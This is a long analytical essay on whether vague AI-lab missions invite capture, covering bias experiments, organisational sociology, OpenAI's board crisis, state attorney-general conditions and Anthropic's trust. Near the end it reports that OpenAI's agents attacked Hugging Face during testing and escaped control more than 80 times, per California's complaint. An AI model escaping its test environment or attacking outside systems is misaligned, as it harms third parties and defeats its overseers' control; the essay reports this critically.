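Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias either. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports a study in which 139 auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Half of them imagined that the company had hired them, and they were about 30% more likely than the others to find that the accounts complied with the rules. No money depended on their answers, so imagining a client was apparently enough to bias their judgment.

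The result about timing probably applies best to OpenAI. In 2017 its founders were working out what the mission required while they bargained over their own shares and titles, like the students who knew their roles before opening the file. The experiments suggest that this order is the most likely to produce a self-serving reading, and Sutskever and Brockman's email suggests that it did. A developer could reverse the order by having people without shares decide what the mission requires before anyone discusses ownership. OpenAI partly did this in 2019, when it barred directors with a stake from voting on conflicts between investors and the mission.

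The ambiguity experiments fit this case less well. Haisley and Weber's participants were unsure of odds, not of the meaning of a word, so their result applies more directly to forecasts, such as how much AGI will cost or how careless a rival would be, than to what "benefits" means. This may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's argument for restructuring relied mostly on forecasts. OpenAI's founders had also accepted donations from people who trusted them, which makes them more like Van der Weele and colleagues' participants, who resisted the excuses, than like students dividing an experimenter's money.

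Boards and founders also decide in groups, whose members can correct each other. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that they had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI while Altman "stood his ground". But if all the members hold shares, they may just agree on the convenient reading faster.

None of the experiments can establish whether Brockman, Altman or Musk was self-serving. In the motorcycle case, the bias appears as a gap between two groups, and a single prediction can't reveal whether the student who made it was biased. In the lawsuit, the two sides similarly found support for themselves in the same journal, but Musk and Brockman also had different memories and information, so they might have disagreed even if both had read the journal fairly.

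## Does a vague mission invite capture?

A mission can stop restraining a company even if its founders are sincere. Capture is the state in which people read a mission to suit themselves and it no longer restrains them, and honest people can bring it about as well as liars. The argument that a vague mission invites capture has four premises:

1. The mission rules out few courses of action.
2. The people who carry it out also decide what it means.
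3. Their interests favour some readings over others.
4. Nobody else can overrule them cheaply.

If all four premises are true, conduct will tend to follow the interests of the people in charge while the mission's wording stays the same. But only the first premise concerns vagueness. People who interpret their own mission, gain from certain readings and answer to nobody could also rewrite a precise mission, so anyone making this argument has to show that vagueness makes capture easier.

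### Four accounts of how it happens

The journalist Karen Hao makes this argument about OpenAI in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In a passage quoted in a review on the website Prometheus Root, she writes that people can reinterpret the vague mission "to direct the centralization of talent, capital, and resources however the centralizer wants". According to IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, which summarises her account, OpenAI's founders needed researchers who might otherwise work at Google, and competed for them on mission instead of salary. Companies justify the capital with a version of the racing argument. Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that each company claims to be morally better than its rivals and therefore to need the resources to beat them.

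Hao also describes OpenAI using the mission as a defence. She had reported on Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour reading violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter. By her account, the company replied that this was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity. The reply makes some sense as a defence of building the filter but not of the workers' pay, and the mission doesn't indicate what they should have been paid.

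Hao has broad evidence from interviews with about 260 people, some 90 of them from OpenAI, though Altman would not speak to her. But "however the centralizer wants" goes too far, because in 2024 Altman wanted to end the charity's control of OpenAI and did not succeed. Hao told Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025) that she found it hard to tell whether Altman believes in AGI's promise or just finds the belief useful, but her thesis does not depend on the answer.

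Older sociology helps explain why the people in charge get to interpret a purpose. In 1911 Robert Michels argued that a small group of officials ran the German Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy, because a large organisation needs full-time leaders. These leaders acquire skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the money and the newspapers. They also depend on their posts, so they come to protect the organisation even at the expense of its aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. It supports the premises about who interprets a mission and who can overrule them. But the party's programme included demands as specific as an eight-hour working day, so if Michels was right, capture doesn't require a vague mission.

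Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority showed how outsiders can capture an organisation. The authority, a federal agency, promised to work with the "grass roots". To win local support, it let agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers, run much of its farm programme. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to remove a threat. The outsiders then steered the agency towards their own interests, and the phrase "grass roots" was too vague to prevent it. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft looks similar. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes Altman's reinstatement in November 2023 to Microsoft, as both investor and supplier, and to staff whom OpenAI could not replace.

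Goal displacement happens when an organisation neglects its professed goals in favour of others, often its own upkeep. In *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, Warner and Havens (1968) linked it to intangible goals, whose achievement nobody can readily observe. Their explanation doesn't depend on selfishness. Staff want to know whether they are doing well, so they look at what they can count. An AI developer can count users, revenue and benchmark scores much more easily than benefits to humanity.

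A goal can be vague or general without being intangible. A charity that aims to reduce deaths from malaria leaves its methods open, but it can count deaths. On Warner and Havens's account, OpenAI's difficulty is mainly that nobody can tell which of the many strategies its mission allows is working.

### Testing the premises

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The mission rules out little | A developer cites it for opposite courses | A developer gives up something valuable because of it |
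| The same people carry it out and interpret it | Managers choose how to measure success | People without a stake settle a disputed reading |
| Interests favour some readings | Readings change when interests do | A developer keeps a reading that costs it money |
| Overruling them is expensive | It takes a lawsuit, a campaign or a state | A board does it quickly and the decision lasts |

OpenAI has cited its mission as a reason both to operate without investors and to seek them, which is good evidence that the mission rules out little. The main exception is the December 2024 plan, which Chan Loui considered a change of purpose.

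Experts told Ortutay, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly limits this leeway. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) describes five trustees with no financial stake who will eventually choose most of the board. But the trustees do not decide what "benefit" means, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement.

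The experiments on self-serving reading support the premise about interests, and Altman's 2026 principles may be an example. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with everybody having access to it, and leaves out the possibility of many competing providers. That framing lets OpenAI remain a central provider while claiming to spread power.

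Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the best evidence that interests do not always win. Euronews (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the government unfettered access to its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed its own military deal on February 28. Some ChatGPT users then switched to Claude, so the refusal may have helped Anthropic, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

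Overruling the people in charge has been possible but difficult. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Stopping the company's 2024 plan took petitions, an open letter and two attorneys general. Reporting on a paper by the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that ever gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors. The arrangement ended in "spectacular failure" at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI had been through one crisis, and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Anthropic's filing is not a failure.

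### Do charities' missions follow money?

Research on ordinary charities has larger samples, and some of it supports the fear that funders change missions. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents admitted altering priorities or goals to obtain a contribution. It also cites a study of how programmes for blind people shifted towards employable adults, who appealed more to donors.

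Their own results suggest the opposite. They followed 155 charities in Minneapolis and St Paul from 1980 into the 1990s and sorted the mission statements by nine activities, such as housing or culture, and thirteen groups of beneficiaries. They then tested what predicted whether a mission statement would include an activity or group four years later, controlling for whether it already did.

Neither reliance on donations nor the share of income from government had a significant effect in the combined data. In separate analyses of activities and groups, money made no significant difference in 15 of 17 models. The paper concluded that "mission did not follow money".

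Charities did tend to mention an activity or a group of beneficiaries more often if their partners had mentioned it earlier. A charity's partners were the others in the sample with which it exchanged information, staff, clients or facilities, or where its manager knew somebody. The log-odds coefficients were 2.57 for activities and 2.44 for beneficiaries. A charity whose partners all mentioned a group therefore had about 11 times (e^2.44) the odds of mentioning it later as a charity whose partners never did. For an average charity that did not yet mention the group, the model implies that the probability of doing so later rises from about 2% to 18%. The usual effect was smaller, because most charities had some partners that mentioned a group and some that didn't. A charity's own earlier mission predicted its later one much better than its partners' missions did.

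Koch and colleagues also compared the charities' missions with their self-reported activities and found that they matched in all seven kinds of activity. This is some evidence that mission statements are not empty, at least when they name something as definite as housing.

The study is limited evidence about capture because it measures changes in a mission's wording, and a charity can be captured without changing the wording. A charity could keep "housing" in its mission while moving from shelters for the homeless to flats for the middle class, and the study would record no change. About a third of the charities first interviewed had dropped out by the end, and they may have included those that changed course to get money. Also, no donor in the sample was nearly as important to a charity as Microsoft was to OpenAI.

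The finding about partners suggests another reason AI developers might come to resemble one another. They hire each other's researchers and watch each other's products, so they may imitate one another even if nobody has captured their missions.

*Social Purpose Formation and Evolution in Nonprofit Organizations* (Kodeih, Schildt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insiders who reinterpret a purpose are not always bending it to their own ends. The researchers followed a new nonprofit for five years through interviews, observation and its internal archives. Its founders kept to an abstract vision of the future, while volunteers who dealt directly with beneficiaries formed more concrete ideas of what would help. The mismatch caused conflict, but it also led the organisation to adopt a new statement of purpose that it could achieve. Selznick had argued that leaders protect a purpose from drift,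 and Kodeih and colleagues add that members protect it from "irrelevance and inefficacy".

In that case, an abstract purpose allowed people without much formal power to improve it. But volunteers meet the people they are supposed to help, while AI researchers are supposed to help humanity as a whole. Volunteers also have no shares to lose by objecting, unlike most AI researchers. Both groups can threaten to leave, but OpenAI's staff used that threat in 2023 to restore their chief executive. Anthropic's founders came closer to the volunteers, and they had to leave OpenAI to act on their view of the purpose.

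### Similar missions, different legal forms

Lévesque compares the conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar missions but different legal forms. She concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this mainly to the cost of AI, which keeps even successful developers short of money. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Summarising her report in *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), she predicts that stock listings will further weaken incentives to put the mission above profit.

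Her comparison is useful evidence about legal forms. If a trust or a PBC reliably kept a company away from commercial conduct, Anthropic and OpenAI should look quite different from Google by now. The comparison cannot show that vague missions cause the convergence, because all three missions are about equally vague. Showing that would require a developer with a precise mission and similar costs, and none exists. OpenAI's mission stayed roughly the same while its legal form changed, but its costs rose over the same years, so its history doesn't cleanly separate the effect of legal form from the effect of costs.

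The word "any" also means that one counterexample would refute her conclusion, and Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms seems to be one. She could reply that a reputation for principle is good for business. That may be true, but if every costly decision counts as an investment in reputation, no conduct could count against her conclusion.

The companies would object that commercial conduct is how they pursue their missions, so the fact that they behave alike commercially proves little. Anthropic can also point to commitments that an ordinary company would not make. Ortutay reports that it has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) divides its broad purpose into five aims, including safety practices backed by law and benefits that reach people everywhere. These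 aims are easier to discuss than the broad purpose but not much easier to test. One is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and reasonable people could disagree for decades about whether that had happened.

Lawyers disagree about how much the legal form helps. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought him the wrong owner, and that a public benefit charter is meant to prevent this. Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that ordinary companies already give managers much of this freedom, and that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around. Weiss's argument would help explain why Lévesque found little difference. Even on Gadinis's account, the form lets directors put the public first but doesn't require them to.

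### Capital, competition and learning

A developer's conduct could also drift towards profit for reasons other than capture. The most obvious is the need for capital, which would push any developer that way whatever its mission. This need explains OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 fairly well. It explains Google's conduct less well, because Google could pay for AI research out of its other businesses. OpenAI also didn't do everything that would have helped it raise money. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in May 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company".

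The December 2024 plan fits capture better, because OpenAI proposed to give up more than investors turned out to require. A change that goes well beyond its stated justification probably also serves another interest. However, OpenAI might have honestly misjudged what investors would accept.

Competition explains changes that a developer would not have made without rivals. Sutskever gave it as the main reason for secrecy about GPT-4, and Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its promise to pause. If competition is the real cause, developers should become more cautious once their rivals agree to do the same. The joint call in September 2026 for a slower pace is some evidence of this, but an actual slowdown would be much stronger evidence.

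The explanation most favourable to the developers is that they reinterpreted their missions because they learned something. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* illustrates why this is hard to judge through the example of Ben, who lectures his friends at dinner every Friday and later changes course. He may have learned something new or come to take his old commitment less strictly.

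Honest learning should sometimes lead to conclusions that cost the learner money. OpenAI's big changes on openness, investors and advertising all made it easier to earn or raise money, which looks suspicious. But a founder who discovers that the computing power for AGI will cost billions has a reason to reconsider several commitments at once, in the same direction. Learning is therefore a good explanation for seeking investors in 2019. It is a weaker one for removing the profit cap in 2025, for which Altman cited competition rather than any new discovery about how to build AGI.

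### Precise promises that went too

If vagueness were the main problem, precise commitments should last. Google and xAI both dropped precise commitments and kept vague ones.

Google made its commitment in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to identify targets. Google did not renew the contract, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts, and published a list of applications it would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the list covered weapons, other technology meant mainly to injure people or help injure them, and surveillance that violated international norms.

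Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, explaining that "the technology has evolved rapidly" (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well, it has others*). It also said it believed that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

Rapid progress is a good reason to review a pledge but not necessarily to drop it, since better AI makes weapons more dangerous as well as more useful. The point about democracies is stronger, because a democratic government may need modern weapons to defend its people. That supports some military work but doesn't explain why Google also had to remove its limits on surveillance. The *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* from Senator Markey's office criticized the nearest commitment left in the announcement, to "pursue AI responsibly", as vague. Google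 DeepMind's mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, is equally compatible with keeping the old list and removing it.

xAI's case concerns its legal form. It registered as an ordinary company in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, a month later. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", which is as vague as any AI mission. But the status came with a definite duty. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's impact each year, and xAI to publish a report. In May 2024, xAI gave up the status, as the Future of Life Institute records, and it has kept its slogan about understanding the universe.

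These cases show that precision isn't enough to prevent a change. They don't show that precise promises are as weak as vague ones, because any list of broken promises will contain too many precise ones. When a company drops a precise promise, people can date and report it, but there may be nothing to report when it stops honouring a vague one.

People notice even a precise change only if they look for it. Google did not mention the removal prominently, but reporters compared the old and new pages within a day. xAI's change went largely unnoticed until August 2025. In May 2025, xAI was still telling a court that it was a benefit corporation, and Fortune listed it as one that month. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, written after Hao's book came out, still criticised xAI as an example of a badly behaved PBC.

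Suppose a company gains *G* by abandoning a commitment, outsiders notice and can prove it with probability *p*, and the company then loses *L*. A company that cares only about its own interests will abandon the commitment when *G* > *pL*. Making the commitment more precise raises *p* but does not change *L*. For Google, *p* was close to 1, but the pledge had no legal force, so *L* consisted mainly of bad press and unhappy staff. When OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control, *p* was also close to 1, but two states could have taken OpenAI to court, and it backed down.

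With a vague mission, the probability of a penalty (*p*) is low even when the penalty (*L*) is large. A charity can face serious penalties for abandoning its purpose, but someone first has to show that it has done so. Vagueness therefore invites capture by making existing penalties hard to apply. Where there are no penalties, a more precise mission would mainly make it easier for journalists to show that an organization had abandoned it.

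### A detailed mission from 2015

More detail also has a drawback. OpenAI's founders could have written a detailed mission in 2015, based on what they then planned and believed about AI. Some of the clauses below come from their announcement and their application for tax exemption. The clause about games and robots is a guess based on the technical goals OpenAI published in June 2016. Those goals included a household robot and a single agent that could play many games, although they also included an agent that understood language.

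| Clause | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all research and share all patents | Would require publishing how to build models that can attack other companies' computers |
| Live on donations and sell no products | Donations fell far short of what OpenAI expected AGI to cost |
| Work towards AGI through games and robots | Large language models became the main route |
| Build AGI before Google does | Google is one of four leading laboratories |
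| Spread AI as widely as is safe | Still reasonable |
| Let no single person control AGI | Still reasonable, and would have ruled out Musk's terms in 2017 |

The clause about games and robots would have done the most obvious damage, because within a few years OpenAI would have had to ignore its own best results or break its mission. The clause about Google would have aged almost as badly, because it named one rival when the real difficulty was a race among several. Both clauses depended on forecasts, while the last two concern safety and power and would make sense however AI turned out to work.

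This suggests that the founders could have been precise about some things without guessing the future. They could have checked whether each clause would still make sense if their technical beliefs were wrong. That check is much easier in 2026 than it was in 2015, but nobody needed to foresee language models to realise that a research method might fail or that one person might want control.

The ban on products is harder to classify because it was both a forecast that donations would be enough and a restraint on people who might get rich from AGI. The forecast was badly wrong, but the restraint would have been most useful just when donations proved insufficient. If OpenAI had kept the ban, it would probably have become a small research charity. Whether that would have been a failure depends on whether the mission required OpenAI to build AGI itself, and a detailed mission would have had to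 settle that in 2015.

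## Who can hold a developer to its mission

Even if founders choose their clauses well, somebody must decide years later whether the developer has kept to them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, call the public interest "open-textured" because nearly everyone endorses it but people still dispute what it requires in each case. They argue that if nobody can settle the meaning in advance, it matters who decides and whether outsiders can challenge the decision. Outsiders can do so only if they can organise, no single body holds all the power, and they have information that doesn't come from the company.

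An AI developer might answer to a nonprofit board, state attorneys general, courts, shareholders, a trust that appoints directors, or its own employees.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the clearest legal authority over the mission. In November 2023 it used that authority to dismiss Altman. Within days, he returned and independent directors resigned.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports the testimony of Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until the crisis. She had believed OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure as long as its leaders kept the board informed. By 2023 the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury there had been misunderstandings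 and that he had not tried to deceive the board.

The dispute that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman was about honesty more than the meaning of the mission. Disagreement over the mission's meaning came after the dismissal, when most of the staff threatened to leave and OpenAI looked likely to collapse. Helen Toner, a director, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The opposing view was that OpenAI could hardly make AGI benefit anyone if it no longer existed.

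The Charter supports Toner's view, extreme as it sounds, because a mission that OpenAI can fulfil by helping others could in principle continue without the company. Her view is harder to defend under the longer mission statement that OpenAI was giving the IRS at the time, which began "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence". It also depends on where the researchers would have gone. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company had planned to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary. Destroying OpenAI would probably have led many of the same people to build similar systems inside an ordinary corporation, which is hard to count as a gain for humanity.

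The people who removed Altman did not all agree with Toner. Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence against Altman but later voted for his return. He told the court, "I didn't want it to be destroyed", and that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". Toner could have used the second remark to defend letting the company fail, and Altman could have used it to defend changing the company's legal form.

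Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer said Nadella had been instrumental both in the return and in choosing the new board. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier, was ready to hire the whole staff and so had little need to make demands. The board's legal power to dismiss Altman didn't enable it to make employees and investors accept the decision.

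### Two experts on what a board owes its mission

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofit boards normally behave. He said a board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. The lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that the model didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in its 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it received.

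OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission the nonprofit could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more money.

John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said Schizer's opinions were repeatedly wrong and that some lacked quantitative analysis. Another of OpenAI's experts, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, examined the 100 largest US charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit did.

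Coates's criticism matters for whether the nonprofit got a fair price, which requires numbers, but much less for whether a board should tolerate a skipped safety review. Hemel's figures show that OpenAI's structure was common, but the comparison has limits. One of his examples is a trust that runs a school and owns the Hershey chocolate company. Hershey can support the school just by making money, but OpenAI's subsidiary builds the technology that the charity exists to make safe and beneficial, so the charity has to care about how the subsidiary behaves as well as what it earns. Schizer's harshest opinions depended on facts that the jury never decided, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

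### The conditions set by California and Delaware

A charity's beneficiaries usually can't enforce its purpose themselves, so a state attorney general does it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", though only Delaware voters elect the state's attorney general.

In October 2025, both states agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments from the company. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General lists these commitments most fully.

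| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, and no financial interest |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the charity and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| The committee's chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives its papers |
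| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one more director sits only on the charity's board |
| Changes to the mission or to control | The charity gives California 21 days' notice before consenting |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report every year, and its senior staff meet California's lawyers every quarter |

These terms are much easier to enforce than the mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California may also hire experts to review major changes at the charity's expense. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that the attorneys general expressly reserved the right to go to court. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

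Delaware's announcement partly addresses Ebrahim's worry about the missing word "safely" by describing the mission as "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The press release doesn't amend the mission, but it comes from the office that would bring the case, and a director who wanted to delay a risky model could quote it.

The most important gap is that OpenAI has to notify California before it changes the text of its mission, but not before it reinterprets the same text. It could decide that benefiting humanity calls for military contracts, or for releasing models faster, without giving the 21 days' notice. The annual report might reveal such a change, but OpenAI promised reports that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", which leaves little room for admitting failure.

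Attorneys general also have their own interests. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta lists OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions he won, and the memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. A state official can reasonably want these things, but they do nothing for most of humanity, and a company that can threaten to move has some influence over its regulator.

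### The first year

In October 2026, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI's first year under the agreement. They concluded that OpenAI's board governance had met the minimum requirements but not the intent.

OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the charity's board on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The only other such director among the charity's eleven was Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July.

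Christiano has the same vote and access whether or not OpenAI appointed him for publicity after the Hugging Face attack, as the critics suspect. A better objection is that two directors cannot outvote nine. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the charity's board. This most naturally means that someone already on the charity's board in 2025 would leave the company's board. OpenAI instead brought in someone new, which clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the term and which even the critics accept as compliance. The clause is ambiguous even though lawyers wrote it for a single company with a one-year deadline.

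Contrary to another claim by the critics, the memorandum does not require the charity to staff and resource the safety committee properly. It lets the charity demand staff, research and technology from the company without paying, and the charity's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The charity can therefore give the committee a large staff, but nobody has promised California that it will.

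The critics also cite directors' outside interests. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. The critics put Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, but a director can have a financial interest in how fast OpenAI grows without owning any of its shares. Rules that address only ownership of OpenAI would not cover that interest.

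OpenAI's own statements from the year are more favourable. In them, the company emphasises its two pauses in training, its new safety cases and its support for stricter laws, including a letter asking California's governor for shutdown controls and independent audits. These steps are weak evidence that the charity controls the company, since the company might have taken them anyway. When the restructuring took effect, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal is an obvious counterexample, although its failure tends to support his point.

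The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee also has authority over safety practices in model development, so it could have demanded a more secure test environment, but only if its members knew enough about how OpenAI was running its tests.

### California's complaint

In 2026 California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were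 escaping, and has since admitted to losing control of them more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

The state makes these allegations under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business conduct, and a section of the civil code on public nuisances. The claims don't depend on OpenAI's mission, so a company without one could face them too. The state also accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, but it uses that accusation to explain why the attack was foreseeable, not to claim that OpenAI betrayed its mission.

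The choice of law makes sense because judges are used to deciding whether a company misled people or endangered the public, which is what California has to prove here. In a case about the mission, it would have to prove what benefiting all of humanity requires. The attorney general may end up restraining OpenAI mainly by enforcing ordinary laws that he could also enforce against Google or xAI.

### Shareholders and the balancing test

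Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors have to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware's General Corporation Law protects their balancing decisions if they are informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" them.

This is a very forgiving test. Suppose a delay of three months would cost a company $5 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. One board studies the question and delays, while another studies it and releases. Both have almost certainly obeyed the law. A court would step in only if the directors hadn't informed themselves, had a conflict of interest, or had done something no sensible person would do. (On safety and security, OpenAI's directors have the stricter duty to consider only the mission.)

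Few people can bring such a case. The directors owe no duty that a member of the public could enforce, so only shareholders can sue. Under the same Delaware law, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At the $852 billion valuation that Wang reports for OpenAI, 2% would be about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough to sue, but it can already replace the directors, and most of its own directors are among those it would be suing.

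A stock listing can reduce the shareholding needed to sue a developer over its mission. Since Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, $2 million of its shares have been enough, and a listing would have the same effect at OpenAI. An advocacy group could raise that much. But listing also exposes a company to more pressure for profit, which may make the mission harder to follow. Most shareholders also have little reason to sue for the public's benefit when winning might reduce the value of their own shares.

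### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* accepts much of this criticism of the legal form. It explains that a PBC's directors may balance public and private interests but are not directly accountable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to address this lack of accountability. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

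Anthropic changed the arrangement for its share offering. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes a single Class T share that lets the trust elect and remove most of the board. It also describes a new Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven founders and carries 50.1% of the general vote. Neither share pays anything to its holder. Ortutay gives the details of the seven board seats:

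| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Ordinary shareholders and the founders, who have 50.1% of the vote |
| One | The trust, with the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control |

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, gives the trust four directors, which is correct only if the shared seat is included. That seat could decide any dispute in which the trust's three directors disagree with the other three. The trust can't fill it with someone the founders' committee rejects or remove its occupant without the committee's consent. The occupant would be fairly independent of both sides, but the trust could not count on a majority. Delay in filling seats can also favour management. Shortly before the offering, one of the trust's seats was vacant,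 and loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could then break a tied vote.

The trustees have little direct power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise, and they can replace the directors they have the power to remove. If they thought Anthropic was misreading its mission, they would have to find directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to persuade the rest of the board. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay much the same reason for saying that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point.

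Public shareholders have even less influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that these shareholders generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. This protects the mission from investors who want faster profits. It also means no outside shareholder can outvote the founders, whom Anthropic calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their pledge to give away most of their wealth weakens their financial motive, but people can also misread a mission out of pride or ambition. The founders' share lapses only after fewer than three of them have been at the company for 90 days.

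It is still uncertain whether the trust can survive a serious conflict. Before the offering, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned its strength because a large majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If he is right, the people most able to override the trust are the insiders whose decisions it is supposed to check. In October 2026, loops complained that Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not verify exactly how an override would work.

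OpenAI's charity has more power over the company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, since the charity appoints every company director and can halt a release. But most of the charity's own directors also help to run the company, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. No developer has yet given powers like the charity's to people as independent as Anthropic's trustees.

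### Employees

Employees often know more than a board or regulator, and a laboratory can't easily replace them. Employees at OpenAI were powerful enough to reverse a board decision, but that decision was an attempt at oversight.

They also disagree about what the mission requires. Rosie Campbell, whose AI safety job at OpenAI was to think about AGI's risks, testified that the company had become more focused on products and less on research. OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. She left because she saw no suitable place to continue the work, and she thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without it. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that AI development needs huge amounts of computing power. Campbell agreed that commercial products need it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That contradicts the main premise of OpenAI's case for raising capital.

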